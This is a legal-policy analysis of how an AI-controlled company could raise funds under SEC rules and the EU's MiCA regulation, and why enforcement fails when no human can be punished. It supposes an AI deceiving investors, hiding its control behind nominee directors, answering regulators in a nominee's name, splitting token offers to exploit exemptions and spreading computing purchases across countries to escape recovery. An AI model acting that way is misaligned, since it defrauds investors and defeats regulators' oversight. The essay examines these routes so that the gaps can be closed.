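The company with no human officer would first have trouble with the notarised EDGAR application, then with the signature and certification on Form NOR. If it hired a lawyer to do both, it might comply without having an officer. If no human signed, it could not file the notice, and every sale would be unregistered. An AI with no company would fail earlier, under Rule 200(b)(2), because it is neither an individual nor an entity. It could still technically sell the coins from a digital wallet, since no bank or portal has to approve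 the transaction.

Under the fundraising exemption, an informed officer who was a US citizen or resident could serve as the company's only officer and director and provide every signature. The company would also have to keep most of its assets in the United States and run its business there. SEC staff would then review its disclosure and probably ask many questions about the AI.

A nominee living in the United States could provide the same signatures. The company needs only $5 million, so it could use Tier 1 and avoid the audit. The SEC's staff would then be the only outsiders who had to examine the company before the sale, and the AI could answer their letters in the nominee's name.

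Without a human officer, the company could not use the fundraising exemption. It would have no officers or directors who were US citizens or residents, and nobody to sign as principal executive, financial or accounting officer. A lawyer could not sign instead, because the lawyer would have to file evidence of authority from an officer, and the company would have none.

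## The European Union's rule that a token offeror be a legal person

The SEC's proposed exemptions would exclude an AI that sold coins from its own wallet. The European Union already has a stricter rule. Since 30 December 2024, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has prohibited offering an ordinary token to the public unless the offeror "is a legal person". Neither a human developer nor an AI can be the offeror, but a company that an AI controls can.

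MiCA does not cover shares or other financial instruments, so a token that pays a share of profits would probably fall under the EU's prospectus rules. Suppose instead that the Example company sells Europeans its robot coin, which gives them no right to profits, and tells them that the AI will spend the money on computing capacity.

### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023) requires the offeror to write a disclosure document called a white paper, send it to a national authority and publish it online. Advertising must be fair and cannot start before the white paper is published. The offeror must also act honestly, manage conflicts of interest and serve the best interests of the token's holders.

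The company sends the white paper to the authority at least 20 working days before publishing it, and explains why the token is neither a financial instrument nor a stablecoin. The authority cannot make the company wait for approval. The white paper's first page must warn readers that no authority has approved it. After publication, the company can sell the token throughout the EU, in any amount and to anyone.

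The company does not have to be European. If it has no office or branch in the EU, it can notify the authority of the country where it first plans to offer the token. Even a Cayman Islands LLC with no humans could meet this part of the rule.

MiCA protects buyers' money better than Rule 506 does. While an offer with a closing date is open, a bank or a licensed crypto firm must hold the proceeds. Ordinary buyers can usually cancel within 14 days, but not after the offer closes. The article granting this right sets no minimum length for an offer, so an AI could open and close its sale on the same day, leaving buyers only hours to cancel. A supervisor might consider that unfair to buyers.

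### What the white paper reveals about control

According to Springlex's *Disclosure items for the crypto-asset white paper* (2023), the white paper gives the offeror's name, legal form, address and registration date. It also gives a legal entity identifier, a standard code that distinguishes one company from another, or a national equivalent. A company that uses a legal entity identifier must keep it valid and renew it (Springlex, 2025). The identifier does not show whether a human or an AI makes the company's decisions.

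The white paper must also identify the members of the company's management body and give their functions. MiCA defines this body as the one appointed under national law to set the company's strategy and oversee its management, and says it includes "the persons who effectively direct the business". If an AI directs the business, there may be no such person. The company could still list a nominee board, because the board is appointed under company law and has the necessary powers.

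The management body must state that the white paper complies with the law and that, to the best of its knowledge, the information is fair, clear and not misleading. A nominee who knows nothing about the business could honestly make the second statement, because it covers only what they know. The requirement would be more useful if the board had to confirm that it had investigated.

However, the white paper must describe the project and its risks, and it cannot omit material information. The Example company would find it hard to meet these requirements without mentioning that an AI chooses its products and spends its money.

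### Liability under Article 15

If a white paper is incomplete, unclear or misleading, Article 15 makes the offeror and the members of its management body liable for buyers' losses. The offeror cannot exclude this liability by contract. Unlike Section 11 of the US Securities Act, Article 15 does not set out a due diligence defence. It also does not mention what the managers knew, so a nominee who signed a false white paper in good faith could still have to pay.

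Buyers must present evidence that the white paper broke the rules and that relying on it affected their decision to buy, sell or exchange the token. Someone who bought the robot coin after seeing a funny post, and never opened the white paper, would struggle to show that reliance.

National law can add to these rights. In Germany, buyers can demand their money back from the offeror and its managers if a required white paper is missing, as Johannes Wirtz, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, explains in an article for Conventus Law.

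### Stablecoins need authorisation

MiCA is much stricter about stablecoins. It divides them into e-money tokens, which track one official currency, and asset-referenced tokens, which track anything else, such as gold or several currencies. Only an authorised bank or e-money institution may issue an e-money token.

A company that wants to issue an asset-referenced token must normally be established in the EU and obtain authorisation. It must identify its managers and prove that they have no relevant criminal record, that together they have the knowledge to run the business, and that they will give it enough time. Anyone with at least 10 percent of the capital or votes must also be of good repute. A nominee like Lu Zhang, who directed scores of companies, would have trouble proving she had the time or knowledge.

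These checks can stop a company from issuing a token. The German company Ethena GmbH applied to issue a dollar-linked token, but the regulator, BaFin, found serious deficiencies in the application. BaFin also thought that a sister company's related token was probably a security. Ethena withdrew in April 2025, according to Legal 500's *GG Thinks* (2026). Freshfields' *MiCA under Review* (2026) reports that no company had obtained authorisation for an asset-referenced token by June 2026. The European Commission has asked whether this is due to low demand or overly strict rules.

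A small issuer of an asset-referenced token needs no authorisation and does not have to be established in the EU if the average value of its tokens in circulation never exceeds €5 million over twelve months. It still has to submit a white paper to the regulator, including a statement from its management body.

### Which exemptions keep the legal-person condition

Article 4 has two groups of exemptions. The small and restricted offers in the table's top three rows need no white paper, but the offeror must still be a legal person, advertise fairly and act honestly. None of MiCA's rules on ordinary tokens apply to the other four kinds of offer, so their offerors need not be legal persons.

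| Exempt offer | Must the offeror be a legal person? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To fewer than 150 people in each member state | Yes | Counts everyone who receives the offer, not just buyers |
| Up to €1 million in 12 months | Yes | Counts all sales of the token in the EU |
| To qualified investors only | Yes | Nobody else may hold the token |
| Free tokens | No | Not free if recipients must provide personal data or anything else of value |
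| Tokens created automatically as a reward for running the blockchain | No | Does not cover tokens that a company sells |
| Tokens that give access to an existing product or service | No | The product or service must already be available |
| Tokens that work only with a limited network of merchants | No | The offeror must notify the authority if sales exceed €1 million in 12 months |

The 150-person exemption would not help the Example company much. The company could approach at most 149 people in each of the 27 member states, or 4,023 in total. If one in twenty bought tokens, it would need about $25,000 from each buyer to raise $5 million.

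The €1 million exemption may be easier to exploit, because it applies to the offer of "a crypto-asset" and does not mention the offeror's other tokens. An AI could create five coins and argue that each had its own limit. A supervisor might reply that the coins were really one offer, especially if they all paid for the same computing capacity.

The exemption for existing services would cover the Example company's voucher for a year of bookkeeping. Even an AI with no company could sell such a voucher without breaking the legal-person rule, though customers would have nobody to sue if the service stopped.

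A company loses all seven exemptions if it announces plans to list the token on a trading platform. According to a Commission answer in the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Exemption from white paper requirements when offering a crypto-asset* (2026), this rule covers only platforms whose operators are established in the EU. An AI could therefore use an exemption to sell tokens in France while openly planning to list them in Singapore.

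### When a platform writes the white paper

Article 5 sets nearly identical conditions for anyone who asks for a token to be listed on a platform in the EU. The platform's operator can agree in writing to prepare and notify the white paper, but whoever requests the listing must still be a legal person. The operator can also list a token without a request, in which case it must meet the conditions itself and becomes liable for any white paper it writes.

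This means a token can reach European buyers even if its creator has no company. For example, Glauberman, Juskin and Alijev (2026) report in *Study* that a German compliance firm has filed a white paper for GOAT, the anonymously created coin that the chatbot Truth Terminal promoted. Buyers can therefore read a white paper that neither the chatbot nor the coin's creator had to write.

### Tokens with no identifiable issuer

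A token may not need a white paper if nobody can identify its issuer. Bitcoin is the usual example, because software creates new coins and no company sells them. Recital 22 in MiCA's introduction excludes such tokens from the regulation's rules on issuing and offering. It also excludes fully decentralised services that have no intermediary.

On 18 February 2026 the Commission confirmed in ESMA's *Application of Title II requirements to CASPs operating a trading platform* (2026) that a platform need not write a white paper to list a token that has no identifiable issuer. The platform must still decide whether an issuer exists and whether the token is suitable for listing.

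Wirtz objects that recitals are not binding and that MiCA does not explain the difference between an issuer nobody can identify and one nobody has identified yet. He adds that MiCA puts the duty to write a white paper on the offeror, who can write one even if the original issuer is unknown. He warns that under the Commission's reading, the creators of meme coins benefit from hiding their names.

His last objection is especially relevant to AI. MiCA defines an issuer as a natural person, a legal person or another undertaking. An AI that created a coin from its own wallet would not fit that definition, so the coin might have no identifiable issuer even if the AI publicly announced that it had created it. The AI might then not have to publish a white paper, though a company that openly used an AI to run its business would.

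A supervisor would probably look for a person behind the AI, such as the developer who released it or a company that advertised the coin, and treat that person as the offeror. That would work in most cases, but not if the founder had disappeared and the AI did its own marketing, because the ban in Article 4 applies only to a "person".

The Commission is considering how to decide whether a service is fully decentralised. Freshfields lists possible criteria, including whether there is an identifiable intermediary and whether somebody holds "admin keys", which allow changes to the software. The admin-key criterion would work better for AI, because a service whose keys an AI holds is under central control even if no human or company can be identified as the intermediary.

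### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

EU authorities had received 741 white papers for ordinary tokens by 23 February 2026, according to Glauberman and colleagues, who run a consultancy that helps crypto companies obtain licences. Exchanges and compliance firms had filed 230 of them, including some for Bitcoin. By 3 July, Ireland had 340, followed by Malta with 155 and Germany with 141, according to *Asset-Class Specific Sustainability Disclosure* (Gallersdörfer, Klaaßen and colleagues, 2026).

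Most of the companies behind these tokens are based outside the EU, so an AI-controlled company in the Cayman Islands would not stand out by its address. Of the 431 filings that Glauberman and colleagues attribute to independent projects, 269 came from companies with head offices outside the EU, including 88 in the British Virgin Islands and 44 in the Cayman Islands. Another 70 came from companies based in the EU or its close partner countries, and the rest gave no location.

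The register cannot show how many tokens have no identifiable issuer, because such tokens need no white paper. Wirtz estimates that tens of thousands of meme coins exist and that most of their creators are unknown.

ESMA's *Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)* page warns that no authority has reviewed or approved the white papers in its register. Since 23 December 2025, companies have had to file them in a machine-readable format. Luxembourg moved notifications to an online portal in August 2026, according to the CSSF's *Notification of white papers under Title II of MiCAR* (2026). These changes make white papers easier to search and compare, but an AI can also easily produce white papers.

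By February 2026, authorities had publicly listed only 57 entities as breaking MiCA's rules, and Italy had listed 55 of them. The count reflects differences between supervisors more than how many companies comply.

Supervisors have paid more attention to exchanges and other crypto firms. A transition period that let existing firms operate without a MiCA licence ended on 30 June 2026, and ESMA (2026) told those still unlicensed to wind down. By 3 July, 282 firms had licences, but only 18 could run a trading platform. According to Legal 500's *MiCAR 2.0* (2026), ESMA called on licensed firms on 8 October to stop, by 8 January 2027 at the latest, services involving stablecoins that break MiCA's rules.

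To get its coin listed in the EU, an AI-controlled company must persuade one of a small number of platforms. Before listing a token, a platform must consider the experience and reputation of the issuer and its development team, so it has a reason to ask who they are. A company that sells coins only from its own website doesn't go through this review.

The Commission must report by 30 June 2027 on how MiCA is working. In its consultation, it asked whether to change the notification system, managers' liability and the rules on how issuers are run, according to PwC Legal's *Scope, stablecoins, CASPs and more* (2026). The Commission could close part of the gap for AI by requiring each white paper to state who or what makes the offeror's decisions.

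### Would a nominee board be enough?

The Example company can comply openly if it has an informed officer. The officer can join its management body, explain the AI's role in the white paper and check the facts before making the required statement. The officer also accepts the risk of having to pay buyers under Article 15.

With a nominee board, the company can satisfy every formal requirement for the robot coin. It is a legal person, it can list real people as its managers, and they can make the required statement. The AI can write the white paper, send it to the Irish authority and start selling about four weeks later. The authority may ask questions or stop the offer, but it does not have to interview the board before sales begin.

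An offer that met the formal requirements would still be unlawful if its white paper hid the AI's control. Buyers could argue that this was a material omission and sue both the company and the nominees. The bank or crypto firm that holds the proceeds might discover the arrangement sooner, since it has to check its customers. As with formation agents, much depends on whether it checks more than a name and a passport.

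A company with no human officer would meet the legal-person condition but would struggle with the management body's statement. If two LLCs managed each other, each might claim to be the other's management body. MiCA does not expressly require the members of that body to be human, but a supervisor could object that neither company effectively directs the other, because the AI directs both.

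## Why enforcement needs someone to punish

If an AI-controlled company uses a nominee board to get a misleading white paper past a European authority, buyers will probably learn the truth only after they have paid. Most American ways of raising money have the same weakness, because even when SEC staff review an offering, they do not audit the company. Securities law keeps companies honest mainly through the threat of later punishment, since people who lie to investors can lose their savings, jobs or liberty.

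Joe Hall, a partner at a large American law firm, writes in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* that enforcement depends on "the ability to attribute conduct to human actors". If an AI decided to lie, there may be no human to whom the lie can be attributed.

### When lying pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. Someone considering an offence compares the gain with the expected punishment, which is the cost of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The threat works if:

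gain < chance of punishment × cost of punishment

Suppose the Example company can raise its $5 million only by falsely telling investors that an experienced human team makes its decisions. Suppose also that it has a 30 percent chance of being punished. The real chance may be lower. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies are detected, and a small private company has fewer people watching it.

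An informed officer can stop the lie by refusing to sign. Suppose the officer would receive $1 million of the proceeds. If caught, the officer would repay it, pay a $500,000 penalty, lose $2 million in future earnings and face a prison term they would pay $3 million to avoid, which adds up to the equivalent of $6.5 million.

In the other two variants the AI decides whether to lie, and it wants the whole $5 million for computing time, which it uses up before anyone sues. The company can then lose only its bookkeeping business, worth perhaps $2 million. If the company has a nominee, the AI also pays $10,000 to hire a replacement.

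| | Informed officer | Nominee officer | No human officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to lie | The officer | The AI | The AI |
| Gain from lying | $1 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost if punished | $6.5 million | $2.01 million | $2 million |
| Expected cost at 30 percent | $1.95 million | $603,000 | $600,000 |
| Chance of punishment needed to deter | Above about 15 percent | None is high enough | None is high enough |

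The informed officer has an incentive to refuse to lie, but the AI has an incentive to lie even if it is certain to be caught, because the company has less to lose than the AI has to gain. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Human-run companies have this problem too, but a court can still send a bankrupt executive to prison.

Punishing the nominee doesn't change the result much. A nominee who understood the risk might turn down the job, but the AI could offer it to somebody else.

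The calculation assumes that an AI weighs gains and losses in this way. A model trained to obey the law might refuse to lie even when lying would benefit it, and a badly designed one might ignore penalties. Arbel and colleagues expect capable AI agents to avoid misconduct if the punishment would set back their goals on balance. That is plausible, but to punish the AI, a court needs something to take away, and here the AI has already used the money.

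### Does personal liability deter people?

People who are caught do suffer. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false company accounts between 1978 and 2006. They found that 93 percent lost their jobs and 28 percent faced criminal charges and penalties, including prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

It is harder to show that the threat of punishment prevents fraud, because nobody can count the frauds that people decided against. In *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), Barzuza and Smith looked at a state whose law protects directors and officers unusually well from lawsuits. Companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. This fits the theory that the threat deters fraud, but the study suggests that companies with something to hide choose Nevada,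 so the difference may come more from which companies the law attracts than from how it changes their managers' behavior.

In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. If that also holds for executives, the number of cases the SEC brings matters more than the maximum prison term.

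The SEC calls holding individuals accountable "one of the Commission's most effective deterrents", according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It states this as a principle, without measuring the effect. The table combines figures from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) and Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) for financial years ending on 30 September.

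| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 456 | 348 |
| Standalone actions | 303 | 235 |
| Standalone actions that charged an individual | About two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Money ordered | $17.9 billion, or $2.7 billion as adjusted | $1.095 billion |
| Money returned to investors | About $262 million | About $731 million |

The 2025 total is so large mainly because it includes judgments from an old $8 billion Ponzi scheme. The totals measure what defendants were ordered to pay, which can be far more than the SEC collects. The money returned to investors is a better measure of what victims receive, although some of it comes from earlier years' cases.

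Cases that bar or suspend people from the industry after a conviction or injunction probably fell, from 69 in 2025 to 47 in 2026 by Bracewell's count. The Legal 500 article reports a rise to 113, but Bracewell attributes the other 66 cases to companies that filed reports late. Bracewell's count is more convincing because the 2025 figure also excludes late filers.

The SEC brought 784 actions in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2026. If the chance of punishment in the example also fell by half, to 15 percent, the informed officer's expected cost would drop to $975,000. That is slightly less than the $1 million gain, so the officer could expect to profit from lying.

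The real chance of punishment for fraud may have fallen by less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the SEC criticizes its past practice of bringing cases to "run up numbers". If it has dropped mostly minor cases, people who commit serious fraud may face nearly the same risk as before.

### Fraud claims need a guilty mind

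Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. It applies to both private placements and public offerings, but anyone who sues under it must prove scienter (intent or recklessness). Private investors must also describe facts that strongly suggest scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents.

Prosecutors usually find this evidence in what a person knew. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, who founded a shopping app called Nate. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines did so by hand, and that he knew the real rate of automation was effectively zero. The Example company might tell the opposite lie, that humans do the AI's work, but its nominee might not know the claim was false.

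A company has no mind of its own, so courts look at the minds of its agents. Some courts require proof that the particular official who made or approved a false statement knew it was false, while others are more flexible. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He reasoned that investors could infer that somebody senior knew the truth, even without naming that person.

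That reasoning works only if there was a person who could have known. Posner also pointed out that an executive who repeats a junior employee's mistake through mere carelessness has not committed fraud. A nominee who signed an AI's figures without checking them could offer a similar defence. The investors would reply that signing without any check was reckless.

If no human knew that a statement to investors was misleading, a court could still treat what the AI "knew" as the company's knowledge. *Operational Agency* (2026) supports this by comparing an AI's pursuit of a goal to a company policy, which courts already use to infer intent. Suppose the AI told investors about every new customer and left out every lost one, fifty times in a row. A court could infer a purpose from that pattern without deciding whether the AI has a mind. The AI's instructions and logs might also be better evidence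 than a human executive's memory.

When a person omits lost customers, courts can infer intent because people who do this usually mean to. Courts have no established rule for software, which might omit them because of a fault in how it reads a database. The most serious result, described in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), is that a claimant cannot even bring a case if the legal test depends on intent and nobody can show it.

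Criminal cases can be even harder. British courts traditionally convicted a company of crimes like fraud only if a person who was its "directing mind and will" had committed them. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) warns that if an AI generates the false claims, the lack of a guilty officer could prevent a prosecution. Britain has since widened the rule to cover senior managers and made it an offence for large organisations to fail to prevent fraud by people who work for them. An AI isn't a person, so it can't be a senior manager, and the Example company is too small for the new offence.

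Under *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the SEC can bring some claims under the fraud ban in Section 17(a) by proving negligence, which is easier than proving intent. The SEC could argue that a sensible company would have checked its AI's statements, whatever the AI intended. Private investors generally cannot use Section 17(a).

### Selling without registration

A company that sells securities without registration or an exemption is liable whether or not it meant to break the law. Under Section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act, buyers can return the security and get back what they paid, with interest, less any income they received from it. They must sue within a year of the violation. The SEC can also seek a penalty and an order against further sales without proving scienter.

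This suits AI-controlled companies much better. If the Example company sold $5 million of shares through public advertising and had no exemption, the buyers would only need to show that the sale took place and was unregistered, without proving what anybody knew. The company would then have to prove that it qualified for an exemption.

Strict liability makes the case easier to win, but investors might still not recover much. If the company had spent the money and had only the $2 million business left, it could repay at most 40 cents for each dollar invested, before interest and legal costs.

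Buyers can also recover from some people who helped sell the shares. In *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a "seller" includes someone who seeks to benefit themselves or the owner financially by persuading others to buy. An informed officer who pitched the shares to investors and earned a bonus would qualify, but a nominee who only signed forms might not, because the AI did the persuading.

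### Owners, deployers and developers

Control person liability under Section 15 of the Securities Act can reach a founder behind the scenes, and it covers both unregistered sales and false registration statements. For fraud under Rule 10b-5, control person liability comes from Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, and the controlling person avoids it by showing that they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation.

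Both sections depend on a violation by the company. If a court decides that the company lacked scienter because only its AI knew a statement was false, there would be no Rule 10b-5 violation for which the founder could be held liable. A claim over an unregistered sale does not require scienter, so investors would do better to bring that claim if they can.

The SEC can also pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to someone violating securities law, but the Supreme Court ruled out such claims by private investors in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994).

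A person who tells an AI to "raise $5 million by Friday and say whatever works" should be easy to hold liable if the AI defrauds investors. The instruction is strong evidence of recklessness, and a court could treat the AI as the tool that person used to commit the fraud. An owner who gave the AI a vague goal and ignored investors' complaints would be harder to hold liable, but the SEC could argue that ignoring the complaints was reckless.

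The developer of a general-purpose model is usually a poor target for enforcement. It does not control its customers' companies and seldom knows what they tell investors. The case against it would be stronger if it learned that a particular customer was using the model to deceive investors and kept serving that customer. The case would be stronger still if the developer could switch off the company's AI and took a share of the money raised.

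None of these claims helps if the founder formed two LLCs, gave them to the AI and left years before the sale. The founder no longer controls the companies and may not have known about the offering, and the AI that controls them is not a person.

### The case against Ooki DAO

In 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, an organisation that had no officers or address. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had run a trading platform through a company called bZeroX. Customers of the platform used borrowed money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 the founders transferred control of the platform to the DAO, which took the Ooki name later and whose token holders voted on how to run the software. The CFTC alleged that the founders made the transfer to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

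A lawsuit cannot proceed until the defendant has received the papers. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum. Someone on the forum soon acknowledged the case and discussed what to do next.

Four groups of crypto investors, lawyers and advocates told the court that Ooki DAO was a technology, and that the CFTC might as well sue the internet. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). The token holders had the keys to the software and could use them to change it, suspend trading or move customers' funds. That made them a group of people with a common purpose, which California law treats as an unincorporated association. Orrick wrote that "someone must be responsible" for the platform's alleged violations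 of federal law.

Orrick also had the CFTC deliver the papers to Bean and Kistner because they held tokens, so the court did not have to rely on the chat box alone.

Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO against the CFTC. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone who did so might establish that they were a member and become personally liable. In *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the CFTC's allegations as true and held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, because that word includes associations. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations.

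He also ordered the website's removal. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 8715-23* (2023), the order covers the companies that hosted the site or registered its name. This was probably the most practical part of the judgment, because a web host can be found and punished. But taking down a website does not delete software from a blockchain, and experienced users may still be able to reach the software directly.

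The SEC could use the same argument, because the Securities Act's definition of a person also includes associations and unincorporated organisations. The decision would be a weaker precedent than the CFTC suggests by calling it "precedent-setting". Although the DAO's supporters argued about the law, the defendant never contested the facts, and no appeals court reviewed the result.

The reasoning would also fail against an AI acting alone. California defines an unincorporated association as a group of "two or more persons". If an AI held all the keys in its own wallet and no human had a vote, there would be no group. If the AI sold voting tokens, the investors who bought them would be the group. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another judge allowed customers to argue that the token holders behind the same software were partners, which could make each of them personally liable. Buyers of an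 AI's tokens might then have to pay for its misconduct because they were the only humans a court could find.

An AI-controlled LLC would be easier to sue than Ooki DAO because it is a legal person, and American states require it to name a registered agent to receive court papers. But a similar penalty might not do much to deter its AI. Ooki DAO's penalty of $643,542 is about 13 percent of the $5 million that the Example company wants to raise.

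### Can gatekeepers do the job instead?

If punishment does not deter an AI, the law can threaten to punish the businesses it needs. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory of this approach, called gatekeeper liability, in a 1986 article. He argued that it makes sense when penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer, somebody else can reliably block the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and the wrongdoer cannot find a gatekeeper more willing to cooperate.

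The first condition describes an AI-controlled company well. An auditor is much easier to deter. Suppose an auditor charges $15,000 and skips the questions that would expose a nominee. If skipping them carries a 5 percent risk of having to pay investors $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000, more than three times the fee, so the auditor should ask the questions or refuse the client.

Gatekeepers also have reputations to protect and expect to stay in business. Legal 500 reports that in 2026 the SEC charged gatekeepers including an audit partner, an audit firm and an accountant who had broken the rules on independence.

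But gatekeepers can fail even when the threat is severe. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it had thousands of partners and clients to lose. A client that pays well gives its auditor a reason to avoid awkward questions. The Example company could also approach one auditor after another until one accepted it, as it could with funding portals.

The larger problem is that some ways of raising money need hardly any gatekeepers. A private placement under Rule 506 requires no auditor or funding portal, and a meme coin may not even require a bank. Adding gatekeepers would also burden honest human founders, even though humans who commit fraud can already go to prison.

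Computing companies might be the most effective gatekeepers for an AI. In the example, the AI uses up its $5 million of computing before anyone sues. If it instead bought three years of capacity in advance, a court could order the provider to stop the service and refund the unused portion to investors, and the AI would lose the remaining computing it had raised the money to buy. A cautious AI would spread its purchases among providers in several countries, or use the capacity quickly.

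Gatekeepers such as auditors and funding portals can replace the informed officer only in offerings that must use them. Like the officer, they can be deterred because someone at the auditor or portal could lose money or a career.

### What could replace the missing defendant?

In *Petition for Rulemaking*, which the SEC received on 7 August 2026, Afshar (2026) asks the agency to let AI systems take the qualification exams for securities professionals and then do jobs such as securities research, investment advice and brokerage. Anyone may submit such a petition, and this one came from outside the SEC and the industry. Afshar writes as the founder of an organisation called Age Reversal Unity.

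Each AI would operate through a "Responsible AI Entity". The entity would have to identify the AI and its main versions, keep records, report serious incidents, hold enough money or insurance, and accept legal responsibility. It could not escape liability by blaming the AI.

These duties would also be useful for companies that raise money, though the petition does not propose that. Identifying the AI's versions would help the SEC tell whether a sanctioned company's AI was now running another company. But the petition requires a responsible entity rather than a responsible human, so an LLC with no members might qualify. Insurance would compensate investors but give the AI little reason to be honest, unless the insurer acted as another gatekeeper by checking how the company worked and then raising its price or refusing cover if necessary.

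In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhuri proposes that the standard of liability depend on how independently the AI acts. An issuer that used an autonomous AI to prepare a registration statement without proper safeguards would be strictly liable for errors. If an AI only helped write routine reports under close human supervision, investors would still have to prove scienter. This would close the gap in fraud law for the Example company's first offering, but it would not solve the problem of collecting the money. An AI-controlled company might also claim more human supervision than it had.

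Courts could also stop looking for the AI's intent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites an argument by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that courts can treat an AI as if it had intentions, or judge its conduct by an objective standard. A court would then ask whether a human who wrote the same statement with the same information would have been reckless. This test is workable and would restore the fraud claim against the company and any founder who controls it, but it would not help against a company with no assets and no founder.

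Andres Knobel proposes that every company have a liable human. This would restore the threat of prison, but it would prevent fraud only if that human could overrule the AI.

Only Congress could make some of these changes, because the Supreme Court has based the scienter requirement on the wording of the statute. In a later article in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, Hall calls for prompt legislation instead of the "trial-and-error enforcement approach" that the government used for crypto. Court cases would take years to produce a rule, and the first ones might have no defendant willing to contest them, as in Ooki DAO.

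A simpler remedy is to reduce what the AI can gain before anyone checks. Suppose a bank held the $5 million and released it in ten payments of $500,000. Before each payment, an independent examiner would have a 30 percent chance of discovering the lie, in which case the payments would stop and the company would lose its $2 million business. The AI would receive about $1.1 million on average, but it would have a 97 percent chance of losing the business, an expected loss of about $1.9 million. Because the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, lying would lose money on average even without a human to punish.

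This assumes that each check is independent, so an examiner who missed the lie once would still have a fair chance of finding it next time. The requirement would also delay honest companies that need all their money at once. Congress or the SEC could limit it to companies that cannot name a human with the power to overrule their AI, but a dishonest company could avoid it by naming a nominee. The bank or examiner would therefore need to meet the named person and confirm that they could stop a payment.
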